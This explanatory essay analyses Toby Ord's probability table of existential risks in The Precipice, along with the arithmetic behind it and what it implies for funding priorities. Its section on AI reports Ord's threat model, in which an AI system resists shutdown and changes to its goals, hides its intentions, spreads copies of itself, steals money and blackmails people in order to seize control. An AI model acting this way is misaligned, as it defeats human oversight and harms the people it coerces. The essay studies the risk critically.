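# Toby Ord's Ranking of Existential Risks in The Precipice

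## The book and its table of risks

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* is a 2020 book by Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. Ord surveys the dangers that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, from asteroid impacts to artificial intelligence (AI), and argues that the world should make reducing them a major priority. Chapter 6 contains a table with a rough probability for each danger over the next hundred years. Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from human values, has the highest probability, at about 1 in 10. If powerful enough, such AI could take control of the future from humanity. Ord puts the probability for all the dangers together at 1 in 6.

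Ord came to the subject from work on global poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members had pledged over $1.5 billion to effective charities by the time of the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020). He also helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. He wrote the book for a general audience. The main text takes up only about 250 of its 480 pages, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, and the rest is notes, references and appendices.

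The book's central claim is that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Ord takes the idea from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in the 1980s helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, the severe cooling that might follow a nuclear war. By many measures technology has grown exponentially, and since the first atomic bomb in 1945 a few people have been able to endanger everyone's future within minutes. Ord sees no comparable growth in humanity's ability to make wise decisions about its long-term interests. On the Future of Life Institute podcast he compared humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so humanity is roughly a fifth of the way through its life. It is strong enough to get into serious trouble, but it rarely plans more than eight years ahead, which is only a few hours when scaled to a human lifetime.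 Ord would rather people work on increasing humanity's wisdom than try to slow technology down, which he thinks is extremely difficult in practice.

"The Precipice" is Ord's name for the period of high risk that began in 1945. He expects it to last a handful of centuries at most, because no species can run such risks for long. It will end when humanity either brings the risk down or suffers a disaster. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 48% chance of surviving four centuries and a 16% chance of surviving ten.

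### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. By potential he means the range of futures still open to humanity, especially the value of the best ones it could realistically reach. An existential catastrophe can take three forms. Extinction leaves only a future without people. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation leaves a few poor options. In the third form, people survive but some political or economic system traps them permanently in a bad future.

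These outcomes differ from ordinary disasters, however large, because they are permanent. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, but civilisation there continued. Covid-19 killed many millions, but Ord said in *The Precipice Revisited*, a later talk on how the risks had changed, that it was not an existential risk. A collapse counts only if humanity is unlikely to recover. In an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that a collapse qualifies if the survivors are more likely to die out eventually than to rebuild, even if the ruined world does not last for ever.

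Under the definition, humanity could also change greatly without an existential catastrophe. Its descendants might differ from present people, and Ord would even accept digital beings as successors if they could achieve the kind of future that humanity could have achieved. But he would count it as an existential catastrophe if successors whose existence had very little value replaced humanity.

The distinction between extinction and existential catastrophe matters most for AI. Robert Wiblin, introducing the table in the interview, mistakenly described its figures as chances of human extinction. Ord said in the same conversation, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He thought it unclear whether even an AI that had gone badly wrong would want to kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. But if people were kept alive only for the AI's purposes,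 they would no longer decide their own future, and Ord counts that as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone dies. His 1 in 10 is therefore the chance that humanity loses its potential through AI. It includes the chance of extinction through AI, which he doesn't state separately.

### Table 6.1

Aird (2020) recorded every row of Ord's table in a public database of existential-risk estimates. The figures below match that record, and the percentages are calculated from Ord's odds.

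| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance within the next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| *Total natural risk* | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
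| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 | 2% |
| *Total anthropogenic risk* | about 1 in 6 | 16.7% |
| *Total existential risk* | about 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

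Ord mainly divides the risks into natural ones and anthropogenic ones, which come from human activity. He estimates that the anthropogenic risk is more than a thousand times higher, largely because humanity has survived natural risks for a long time but has almost no record of surviving its own technology. He counts pandemics that nobody engineered as anthropogenic, and puts "naturally" in quotation marks when describing them, because air travel and other changes in society have altered how diseases emerge and spread.

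Aird's essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) lists what some of the labels cover. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian political scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, hostile or harmful aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. "Unforeseen" risks are those nobody has thought of yet. These last two rows add up to 5.3%, more than engineered pandemics and far more than nuclear war and climate change combined, so a large part of Ord's total comes from risks he doesn't estimate individually.

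It is not certain what the AI row covers. Aird pointed out that Ord's chapter deals mostly with an AI system that seizes control, but that Ord also mentions people gradually handing over more power to machines and the deliberate misuse of very powerful AI. Neither has its own row. The 1 in 10 may include them, in which case it is Ord's figure for AI as a whole. If it covers only a seizure of control, his overall estimate for AI should be higher, unless he considers the other two risks negligible. It seems unlikely that he left them out for that reason, because the table includes a risk of only 1 in a billion.

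### How to read the numbers

The figures are Ord's degrees of belief. In the chapters on individual risks he reports scientific estimates where they exist, such as the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will strike the Earth this century. Estimating the existential risk requires further guesses, such as whether people could deflect the asteroid or live on stored food. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to "cordon off" these judgements in the table, and that he did not expect the text to compel a reader to accept them. He published the figures because words such as "serious" are too vague. A one-in-a-million danger can be serious enough to justify wearing a seat belt, so readers could not tell from the word alone whether he meant a risk of that size or a far larger one.

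Ord aimed only to get the order of magnitude right. In the table's caption he writes that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". A factor of 3 either way would put unaligned AI between about 3% and 30%, and nuclear war between about 0.03% and 0.3%. A commenter on Aird's essay noted that this factor is close to the maximum error from rounding a number to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

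Aird found even the caption's margin of error surprisingly precise given how little evidence there is about such events, and thought that uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude might remain appropriate after years of study. The possible error is also asymmetric, since the true risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than Ord's figure but not a hundred times higher, which would put it above 100%. Ord said in the interview that an estimate of 2% for AI was "not all that different" from his own, although the two differ by a factor of five, more than the caption allows.

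Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, though the deaths may come much later. For an approaching asteroid, that point would be the last chance to launch a deflection mission or to begin storing enough food. The table would also count a case in which climate change might pass the point of no return this century but cause civilisation to collapse only in a later one. Ord chose this convention because it directs attention to the time when action can still make a difference.

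The table covers only the next hundred years, but Aird's database also includes Ord's estimate for the whole future. He thinks there is about a 1 in 2 chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it. Since he gives humanity a 5 in 6 chance of getting through the coming century, this implies about a 3 in 5 chance of success from then on.

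Ord's estimates already account for humanity's likely response to the risks. Many forecasts are for business as usual, in which people keep giving a problem about as much attention as they do now. Ord puts the total risk under business as usual at about 1 in 3, twice the figure in the table. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove in time. He thinks a determined effort could remove nearly all the risk.

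He gave Wiblin and colleagues two reasons for expecting this response. First, the power of AI and biotechnology will become impossible to ignore as they mature, and near misses will probably alarm people. Second, he believes the case for protecting humanity's future can persuade almost anyone when someone makes it well. He halves the business-as-usual risk based on these predictions about politics and public opinion. For a reader who expects governments to react late or badly, a figure closer to 1 in 3 is a better starting point.

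Ord nevertheless kept 1 in 6 as his main estimate, because a probability normally means one's best guess about what will happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that effort stays at its present level or that it keeps growing at its present rate. But he allowed that 1 in 3 might in some sense deserve to be the headline, since it shows how much people could gain by acting.

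### From the rows to 1 in 6

The simplest way to combine the rows is to add them, leaving out the subtotals:

10% + 3.33% + 3.33% + 2% + (3 × 0.1%) + (2 × 0.01%) + 0.0001% ≈ 19.0%

The stellar-explosion row is too small to affect the result. Adding the risks together gives the correct total if no two of the catastrophes could both happen. Otherwise, the sum counts some futures twice, such as a century in which an engineered pandemic and an AI system would each have destroyed humanity's potential.

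Suppose instead that the risks are independent, so that escaping one tells us nothing about the chance of escaping another. The chance of avoiding all of them is then the product of the chances of avoiding each:

0.9 × 0.9667² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² × 0.999999 ≈ 0.822

Subtracting this from 1 gives a total risk of about 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, if the risks are independent. The sum of the risks is 1 in 5.3. Ord rounds to 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

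The risks are unlikely to be fully independent. A world that handles AI carelessly may well handle pathogens carelessly too. The catastrophes would then tend to fall in the same futures, which lowers the total risk. In the extreme case, every other catastrophe would occur only in futures where AI had already caused one, and the total would fall to 10%, the table's estimate for AI alone. Ord discusses such combinations in chapter 6. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in a fault-finding exercise wrote about that chapter, calls his mathematics of combined risk "very solid".

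The total depends much less on the choice of method than on the size of a few rows. AI accounts for slightly more than half of the simple sum, and AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows together account for 98%. Dividing Ord's AI estimate by three would lower the independent total from 17.8% to about 12%, while tripling it would raise the total to about 36%. Tripling the estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together would raise the total from 17.8% to only 18.3%.

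## How Ord reached the numbers

Ord had much better evidence for some risks in the table than for others. For natural risks, he could use the fossil record and astronomers' surveys. For nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, he had known mechanisms and partial precedents. For unaligned AI, the largest risk in the table, he relied on a chain of reasoning and a survey of researchers.

### Natural risks and the survival record

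*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Suppose that natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each of those centuries. The chance of surviving all of them would then be

0.99^2000 ≈ 0.000000002

or about 2 in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly well below 1%. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 37%, and humanity's survival would be no surprise. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the record puts natural risk below roughly that level. The argument covers every natural hazard at once, including any that nobody has discovered yet.

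Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out the limits more carefully. They assumed a constant annual extinction rate μ, which makes the chance of surviving for t years e^(−μt). They then looked for rates that would make humanity's survival so far very unlikely. Over 200,000 years, an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 leaves a 1 in 10 chance of survival, and an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 leaves a chance of one in a million. They concluded with "modest confidence" that the true risk is below the first rate, and with near certainty that it is below the second. Starting from older fossils gives lower limits. The century figures below are the annual risks multiplied by 100.

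| Survival record | Limit with modest confidence, per year | Per century | Limit with near certainty, per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 230 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

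Ord's total for natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, is just below the lowest of these limits. That limit is the least secure, because the genus survived while species within it, such as *Homo erectus*, died out. But the lifespans of those species suggest a similar risk. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, which implies a risk between 1 in 6,200 and 1 in 9,700 per century.

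The survival record might be misleading if only long-lived species can study their own past. If science takes a very long time to develop, every species that practises it will find a long history of survival, however many others died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how a species becomes capable of such research. If the change happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias at most roughly doubles the limits. This is because, with a high extinction rate, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so early and would see a short record. The bias becomes severe only if early science is virtually impossible, for example if it always takes a fixed 195,000 years. The researchers found this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour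 spread through Europe and western Asia.

For asteroids, Ord also had direct observations. Astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. They have also found about 95% of the roughly 920 between one and ten kilometres across. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) gives the book's odds with and without this knowledge. The chance of an impact by an asteroid of one to ten kilometres is 1 in 5,000 in an average century, but 1 in 120,000 in the next century. For the largest asteroids, it falls from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million.

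Ord's estimate for impacts, 1 in a million, is far above that last figure. It also covers comets and smaller asteroids, which must account for nearly all of it. Comets are harder to detect than asteroids and often travel faster. The odds for large asteroids are low because astronomers know their orbits, not because of any defence. Ord was surprised to learn that no existing deflection method would work on a ten-kilometre asteroid, which has about a thousand times the mass of a one-kilometre one.

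Volcanoes are harder to assess. Ord puts the chance of a supervolcanic eruption, one that releases more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock, at about 1 in 200 per century. His existential risk of 1 in 10,000 implies that about one such eruption in 50 would destroy humanity's potential. At the 1-in-200 rate, humanity would already have lived through about ten of them. Ord gives stellar explosions a tiny risk because a star would have to explode within about 30 light years to be dangerous, and no star that close seems near the end of its life.

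The survival argument works only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen. It puts only a weak limit on the risk from dangers that people have created, because the record is so short. Cities and writing are about 50 centuries old, so Ord's rough method allows a risk of up to 2% per century. Industrial civilisation is about two centuries old, so the same method allows up to 50%.

### Nuclear war and climate change

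Ord guessed that there was a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years, and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. He multiplied the two to reach 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

The second guess depends mainly on nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would rise too high for rain to remove it and would cool the planet, shortening growing seasons around the world. Ord had expected a higher risk, but he changed his mind largely because the scientists now working on nuclear winter do not think it would cause extinction, although Sagan had thought it could. New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would have fisheries and a milder coastal climate, and Ord could not see why civilisation would collapse there. Much of the remaining 2% comes from what researchers may have missed, since nuclear weapons existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter.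 A future arms race could also produce much larger arsenals.

The 5% looks low beside the history of the Cold War. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Ord described a Soviet submarine that US ships were trying to force to the surface during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. The captain ordered the crew to fire a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. The order failed only because the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in that crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report. If Kennedy was right, and 2% of such wars would be existential catastrophes, that one year carried an existential risk of at least 0.7%, about seven times Ord's figure for a century. Kennedy's odds were also a guess, and a nuclear exchange might have stayed limited, but someone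 who gives his odds much weight should put the existential risk from nuclear war higher than Ord does.

Ord gave climate change the same estimate as nuclear war, but reached it differently. He had hoped to show that climate change posed almost no existential risk, but could not. He first considered a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and the Earth becomes like Venus. A paper in *Nature* concluded that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this. But scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse" effect, which might add about 40°C. Melting permafrost and methane-rich ice on the sea floor could also release enormous amounts of carbon. Scientists expect any such release to be partial or very slow, but Ord found it hard to put a firm limit on it.

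Even ordinary warming was very uncertain. When Ord wrote, the standard estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and scientists thought there was only a two-thirds chance that the true value was in that range. With one to two doublings, warming could be from 1.5°C to 9°C.

Ord nevertheless found no plausible way for heat to cause human extinction. He looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and thought substantial areas, such as coasts and high plateaus, would still be habitable. He was more pessimistic in a paper with Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, which describes a planet 20°C warmer as "largely uninhabitable for humans". His 1 in 1,000 estimate mostly reflects his doubt that scientists have thought of every mechanism. It is a judgement about the limits of climate models, so better models could change it considerably in either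 direction.

### Pandemics

Pandemics have killed a larger share of humanity than any other kind of disaster for which Ord gives figures. The Black Death killed between 5% and 14% of the world's people. The diseases that Europeans took to the Americas may have killed 90% of the people there, about a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed about 5%. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000 because humanity has survived disease throughout its existence. Air travel has made people more vulnerable, while medicine, quarantine and the spread of people across the globe have made them safer. He guesses these changes roughly cancel out.

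His estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, is more than 300 times higher. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host helps a germ only if it helps it spread. A person designing a weapon can aim directly at killing. Ord considers three sources of danger:

- Scientists sometimes make pathogens more infectious or deadly in order to study them. Laboratories do leak: in 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-security British site, and escaped again two weeks after the site got its licence back. Ord thinks this research contributes little of the risk, because the altered germs are still fairly similar to wild ones.
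- States have the resources to make far worse pathogens. The Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons for years after it signed the treaty banning them.
- Small groups that want to kill everyone have the worst intentions but the fewest resources. Ord expects them to account for more of the century's risk than states do, because the technology is spreading so quickly. He said that students could use some breakthrough techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, about a year after their invention.

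These points explain why engineered pandemics should be more dangerous than natural ones, but not why the chance should be 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300. Ord offered no breakdown like the one for nuclear war. He also admitted to holding back "quite a lot" about the worst possibilities to avoid giving anyone ideas. This is sensible, but it means readers can't check one of the largest numbers in the table.

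### The argument about AI

Ord calls his argument about AI the book's most speculative case for a major risk. The magazine *Nautilus* published an authorised excerpt, *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), and a forum post, *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, reproduces more of the section.

Ord first argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, decide their own future because they have unmatched mental abilities, including the ability to communicate and work together. If researchers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or surpass people across almost every domain, humanity would lose the advantage that gave it control. Ord saw signs that AI systems were becoming more general in the 2010s. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess to grandmaster level in four hours, and the same algorithm mastered Go within eight.

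Humanity could still keep control if such a system obeyed people or shared their goals, but Ord argues that nobody knows how to ensure this. He considers systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn the most reward. Designers could write the reward rules themselves, but human values are too complex to write down. The agent could instead infer the rules by watching people, but researchers could not yet recover the full range of a person's values this way, and people disagree with one another. Ord concludes that any near-term attempt would leave out important parts of human values. Some developers might not try, because they wanted to win wars or make money.

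People might be unable to switch off a system that went wrong. An agent earns no more reward once it is switched off, so a sufficiently intelligent one would have a reason to prevent it. For the same reason it would resist changes to its goals and try to gain resources. It would also have a reason to hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it, since they would interfere if they noticed. The system wouldn't need to feel fear or hatred to do any of this. Some sceptics object that a system clever enough to take over the world would surely understand that people didn't want this. Ord agrees that it would understand, but the difficulty is to make it care, so that it changes its own goals when it notices the conflict instead of working around people.

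Ord's last step is to explain how a computer program could gain power over the physical world. He thinks it would not need robots, because Hitler and Stalin gained power mainly by persuading other people to fight for them. In his example, an AI system copies itself to thousands of poorly protected computers, which makes it almost impossible to delete. It then takes over millions more, steals money through them, and pays, blackmails or persuades people to work for it. Criminals have already done each of these things. In a final stage that Ord describes as more speculative, the system could improve its own intelligence, develop weapons or manipulate world leaders.

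Ord says people would build something so dangerous because researchers disagree about the danger, and those who worry least will be the ones who go ahead. Some might also accept a 10% risk to everyone in return for most of the benefits. Governments could restrain them, but face the same temptation when they compete with each other.

### 50% times 20%

Ord summarised his AI estimate to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two probabilities:

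50% (AI more intelligent than humanity this century) × 20% (humanity then loses control of its future) = 10%

The 50% had some outside support. In 2016 researchers surveyed more than 300 leading machine learning specialists about when AI would outperform people at every kind of work and cost less to use. Their average answer was a 50% chance by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2025. Ord warned that the specialists disagreed widely and that their answers showed only what experts found plausible. Since 2061 falls well within the century, the survey would have supported a figure above 50%.

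Ord had much less support for the 20%. His main reason was that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. But people who expect a problem to be hard may be more likely to work on it. In the 2016 survey, 70% of respondents agreed with computer scientist Stuart Russell's broad argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous. Some 48% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 12% wanted it to have less. Half put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome from AGI, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. These results show that concern about AI was not a fringe view in 2016, but they do not support 20%. Replacing the 20% with 5% would give a total risk of 2.5%, a quarter of Ord's figure.

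### Sceptical starting points

The risks with the longest records have the lowest numbers in Ord's table, and AI, which has no precedent, has the highest. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked Ord whether this lack of precedent was partly driving his estimates, and he agreed the connection was strong. A long record can show that a danger is rare, and without one a danger that looks plausible at first remains plausible. He added that uncertainty about a disaster is usually bad news. If scientists knew exactly how many people a nuclear winter would kill, and some people would survive, they could rule out extinction.

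Ord takes a Bayesian approach, starting with a reasonable probability, called a prior, and adjusting it as evidence comes in. A sceptic might instead start with a tiny probability for any unprecedented catastrophe and raise it only when strong evidence arrives. Ord thinks this may help science avoid false alarms but is a poor way to form accurate beliefs. Since experts think AI may well overtake humanity, he sees no reason to assume that people would almost certainly stay in charge. He suggests that the chance of their losing control might reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Multiplied by his 50% for the first factor, that gives a total risk of 2.5% to 47.5%. This is a good reply to anyone who treats near-zero risk as the default, but it leaves the choice of 20% to personal judgement.

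The book illustrates the disagreement with a conversation between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the bomb would work and take precautions. Szilard turned out to be right, but scientists on the bomb project also feared that an explosion might ignite the oceans, and it did not. Nobody has counted examples of both kinds in a way that would settle which starting point is better.

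Koehler also objected that if uncertainty is a reason for concern, people should worry most about whatever they understand least, and would never run out of things to worry about. Ord accepted that there must be some positive argument for worrying about a danger. He said he would be much less concerned about AI without the comparison with human intelligence and the reasons for expecting capable agents to seek control. His estimate for unforeseen risks is consistent with this answer. People understand these dangers least, yet Ord gives all those from human activity a combined 1 in 30, a third of his figure for AI. He based the estimate on how badly people 50 or 100 years ago would have predicted today's main risks, and admitted that he was less able to explain why it should not be higher.

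Ord also expects the large, uncertain estimates to change the most as people learn more. His figure for AI is an average over a wide range of possible values. Someone who thought the true risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% would also report about 10%, and good evidence could then move that figure to either value. Ord said he would be much less worried if it turned out that advanced AI only answers questions and does not pursue goals, and that nobody can or will turn it into something that does.

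## From probabilities to priorities

Ord does not treat his table as a list of priorities. In chapter 6 he writes that even perfectly accurate probabilities would only measure the size of the risks, "saying nothing about how tractable they are, nor how neglected". A large risk may deserve little extra money if nobody knows how to reduce it, or if plenty of people are already trying. Ord offers several ways to move from the size of a risk to how much effort it should receive.

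### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Ord starts with a framework that effective altruists often use to compare problems. It has three factors:

- Importance is the value of solving the problem. For an existential risk, Ord usually takes this to be the amount that the risk contributes to total risk.
- Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve.
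- Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. The fewer it has, the larger the proportional increase that each extra unit brings.

Multiplied together, they give the good done by one extra unit of resources:

(value of solving the problem) × (share solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase from one extra unit)

Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on reducing a 1% risk, and each 1% increase in spending would remove a thousandth of that risk. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the world already spent $1 billion, the same $1 million would reduce the risk by a tenth as much.

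Some work on large risks had very little funding when the book came out. Wiblin and colleagues noted that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

### The Principle of Proportionality

Ord first considers how the world as a whole should divide its resources. Under his Principle of Proportionality, when tractability is equal or unknown, each risk should receive resources in proportion to its share of total risk. He argues that individuals and groups should then use their own resources to move the world towards that ideal.

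Individual donors need not copy the ideal division. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*, a forum post about donations within effective altruism, advises donors to give only to the area that the movement underfunds most. By the same reasoning, a small donor who thinks AI should get half the world's budget for existential risks might still give everything to pandemic prevention, if that is further below its proper share.

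Ord states the principle without deriving it. One way to derive it is to assume that each risk falls with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the original risk. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Ord credits with the principle, argued that returns should often be roughly logarithmic when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If a solution might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, it may be about as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds the same amount to the chance of success.

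Let p_i be the size of risk i and x_i the amount the world spends on it. If all the risks are equally tractable, the total reduction in risk is proportional to

p_1 log x_1 + p_2 log x_2 + … + p_n log x_n

The amounts x_i must add up to a fixed budget, B. Spending one more unit on risk i adds p_i / x_i to the sum. If this ratio were higher for AI than for pandemics, moving money from pandemics to AI would reduce total risk further. At the best division, the ratio must therefore be the same for every risk. Call it λ:

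p_i / x_i = λ, so x_i = p_i / λ

If P is the sum of all the risks, adding up the spending gives B = P / λ. Substituting for λ gives

x_i = B × p_i / P

Each risk's share of the budget equals its share of total risk, in line with the principle. If the risks differ in tractability, t_i, the same steps give spending proportional to t_i × p_i. The value of one more unit of spending is then t_i × p_i / x_i, which is the three-factor product with 1 / x_i as neglectedness.

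### A portfolio from Ord's table

The shares below are calculated from Ord's table and do not appear in the book. They use the simple sum of the rows, 19.0%, as total risk. The first column of results assumes that all the risks are equally tractable. The next assumes that AI risk is one third as tractable as the others. The last returns to equal tractability but lowers Ord's estimate for AI from 10% to 2%.

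| Risk | Ord's estimates | AI one third as tractable | AI risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 53% | 27% | 18% |
| Engineered pandemics | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Natural risks and "natural" pandemics | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

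With Ord's estimates, AI gets more than half the budget, about three times as much as engineered pandemics. The two tie if work on AI is one third as tractable, and AI falls well behind if its estimated risk is lowered to 2%.

This is hard to reconcile with Ord's remark to Wiblin and colleagues that the right actions "are not that different" at 2% and at 10%. The remark is wrong as a guide to dividing a budget, because AI's ideal share is about two thirds smaller at 2% than at 10%. It is more plausible as a claim that AI deserves serious attention at either probability, since even at 2% the risk from AI would be 20 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

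The remark could also hold for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. If the two risks are equally tractable and the risk from AI is 10%, that dollar should go to AI instead of engineered pandemics unless the world already spends more than three times as much on AI. If the risk from AI is 2%, the dollar should go to AI only if the world spends less than 0.6 times as much on AI as on engineered pandemics. Between those two ratios, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

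Actual spending therefore matters a great deal, and Ord still thinks far too little effort goes into AI safety. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarised Ord's view that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, and that the effort to reduce the risk is "nowhere near commensurate". This is a reason to spend more in total, but it can't show whether the next dollar should go to AI safety or pandemics, because it compares the effort with what is at stake rather than with spending on pandemics. The comparison also depends on what counts as safety work, because AI companies have commercial reasons to make their systems reliable.

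### Tractability and the limits of the rule

The four Red Team critics, who set out to find weaknesses in chapter 6, objected that Ord calls tractability a key factor but hardly tries to estimate it. They accepted that it might be too difficult to estimate, or that the estimates might be similar for every risk, but thought he should have said so.

Differences in tractability could easily change the order at the top of the table. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, another forum post, estimates that tractability varies by two to three orders of magnitude among problems that people spend time analysing. It defines tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. If a doubling solves 10% of one problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress.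 The post's author thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. AI and engineered pandemics differ by only a factor of three in Ord's table, so a modest difference in tractability could reverse them. Tractability could not plausibly make stellar explosions a priority, because Ord's estimate for them is 100 million times lower than his estimate for AI.

The critics suspected that AI risk is less tractable than pandemic risk. Researchers disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold, while the biology of pandemics is fairly well understood, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy. The concern is reasonable, but uncertainty alone does not make a problem less tractable on average. If a solution might be very hard or surprisingly easy, the chance that it is easy could account for most of the expected return from working on it.

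Ord put the chance of losing control to advanced AI at 20% mainly because alignment researchers were finding the problem so difficult. That difficulty makes the risk larger, but it also suggests that each increase in research funding will achieve less. Anyone who rates AI as more important because of this difficulty should also rate it as less tractable, at least through technical research. Diplomacy and regulation might work better. In 2026 Ord argued that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that researchers could come to see some kinds of AI work as wrong.

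The critics also objected that Ord gives no justification for the Principle of Proportionality. They traced it to an article in which Cotton-Barratt presents it as a conjecture. The derivation above justifies the principle if returns are logarithmic and the risks are equally tractable. It does not show whether spending on existential risks has logarithmic returns or how large the total budget should be.

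Logarithmic returns are a poor assumption when part of the required work is predictable. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task that has one part of unknown difficulty and a repetitive part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work. The first 999 units cannot complete the task, however easy the unknown part turns out to be. Some pandemic preparation may be like this, since a country must pay for factories before it can produce large quantities of vaccine.

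In the derivation, p_i is the risk before the spending takes effect, but Ord's table already allows for a response that he expects to halve the total risk. If much of that response goes to AI, AI's share of the original risk is higher than 53%.

The risks may also overlap. If they are independent, eliminating AI risk would lower the total by about 9.1 percentage points, and eliminating engineered pandemics by about 2.8. But if engineered pandemics would ruin only futures that AI would ruin anyway, preventing them would achieve nothing unless someone also prevented the AI catastrophe. Ord argues in chapter 6 that the more positively correlated the risks are, the more the largest ones matter relative to their size.

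### Soon, sudden and sharp

Ord gives extra priority to risks that are soon (they may strike early), sudden (they unfold fast) or sharp (smaller warning disasters are unlikely to come first).

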